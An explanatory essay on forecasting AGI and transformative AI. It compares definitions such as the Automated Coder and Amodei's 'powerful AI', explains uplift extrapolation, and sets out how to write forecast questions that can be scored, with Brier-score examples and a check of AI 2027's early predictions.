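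AGI and transformative AI could arrive far apart in time. The median Metaculus forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4%, based on only 35 responses. The respondents evidently expect AGI to raise growth a great deal without transforming the economy in the tenfold sense.

Forecasters who worry about AI speeding up its own development need an earlier signal, such as the Automated Coder. Software engineering is a large part of AI research, so a company that can automate it may soon make faster progress on the rest. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes later, when AI can do the research without people.

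Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* how they forecast the Automated Coder. They began with METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what length of task would correspond to replacing all the engineers. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds engineers up. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, the extra will reach 4 after 18 months, making engineers five times as fast. Forecasters must still decide how much uplift amounts to full automation. The Automated Coder milestone also depends on what a company would prefer in a choice it will probably never face, so outsiders may not be able to tell when AI has reached it.

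Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" because he thinks the term AGI carries too much science fiction and hype. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner can also run millions of copies, each working faster than a person. Amodei wanted to describe what such systems could do for medicine, poverty and government, for which the number of copies matters as much as the ability of each, so a model that was too expensive to copy would not qualify. According to Kanchwala, Amodei also predicted in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which is a lower standard than being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

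Mowshowitz adds the point of no return, a milestone defined by when human decisions can no longer change the outcome rather than by a test of ability. For a government deciding when safety rules must be ready, this date matters more than the date of any economic effect, and it could come first. Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises in 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and the time they thought they had.

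### Writing a forecast that someone can score

Benaich will have to grade his prediction "AGI 2027" next autumn. He judged two of last year's ten predictions correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Lee reports that Benaich requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" has none. One grader might accept an announcement like Greg Brockman's, while another might insist on LEAP's definition. By Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, AGI already existed when Benaich made the prediction.

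A question can be scored only if it specifies the tasks, the people the system is compared with, the tools and cost allowed, the deadline, and the judges. One such question is "By December 31, 2027, will a single AI system on sale to the public complete at least 450 of 500 listed desk tasks? Independent graders must rate its work at least as good as that of a professional in the top tenth in 2025, at no more than five times the cost." The organisers would publish the kinds of task in advance but keep the tasks themselves secret.

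Metaculus asks when a general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so the question could stay open even if a system had every required ability but nobody had tested it.

An expert panel can judge when no test is practical, but then forecasters must be clear about whether they are predicting the event or the panel's opinion. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised an earlier LEAP question on these grounds. Panellists had predicted how the panel would later judge AI progress, but the institute presented their answers as the chances of different scenarios. Someone who expects 28% of the panel to choose "slow progress" may be almost certain that most will choose another scenario. The institute revised its report, as readers noted under its *Introducing LEAP*.

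The forecast should be a probability. A common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Legg's 65% forecast that Minimal AGI will arrive before 2028 will score (1 − 0.65)², or about 0.12, if it does and 0.65², or about 0.42, if it does not. A 95% forecast would score 0.0025 or about 0.90. A forecaster who says "likely" has to give a number before the forecast can be scored this way.

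A test precise enough for anyone to check is usually narrower than what people mean by AGI. Longterm Wiki warns that a system could pass all four parts of Metaculus's stronger question and still not be able to replace human workers. Sarma and colleagues think this narrowness probably makes Metaculus's dates too early as forecasts of AGI in the broader sense. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking the same people about several definitions, each adding one condition to the last. This would also expose inconsistent answers like those in the AI Impacts survey.

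AGI will arrive at most once under any definition, and it is hard to judge a forecaster on one result, so it helps to make many smaller predictions along the way. *AI 2027* contained enough of them for Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) to check its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they found that measurable progress had been running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%.
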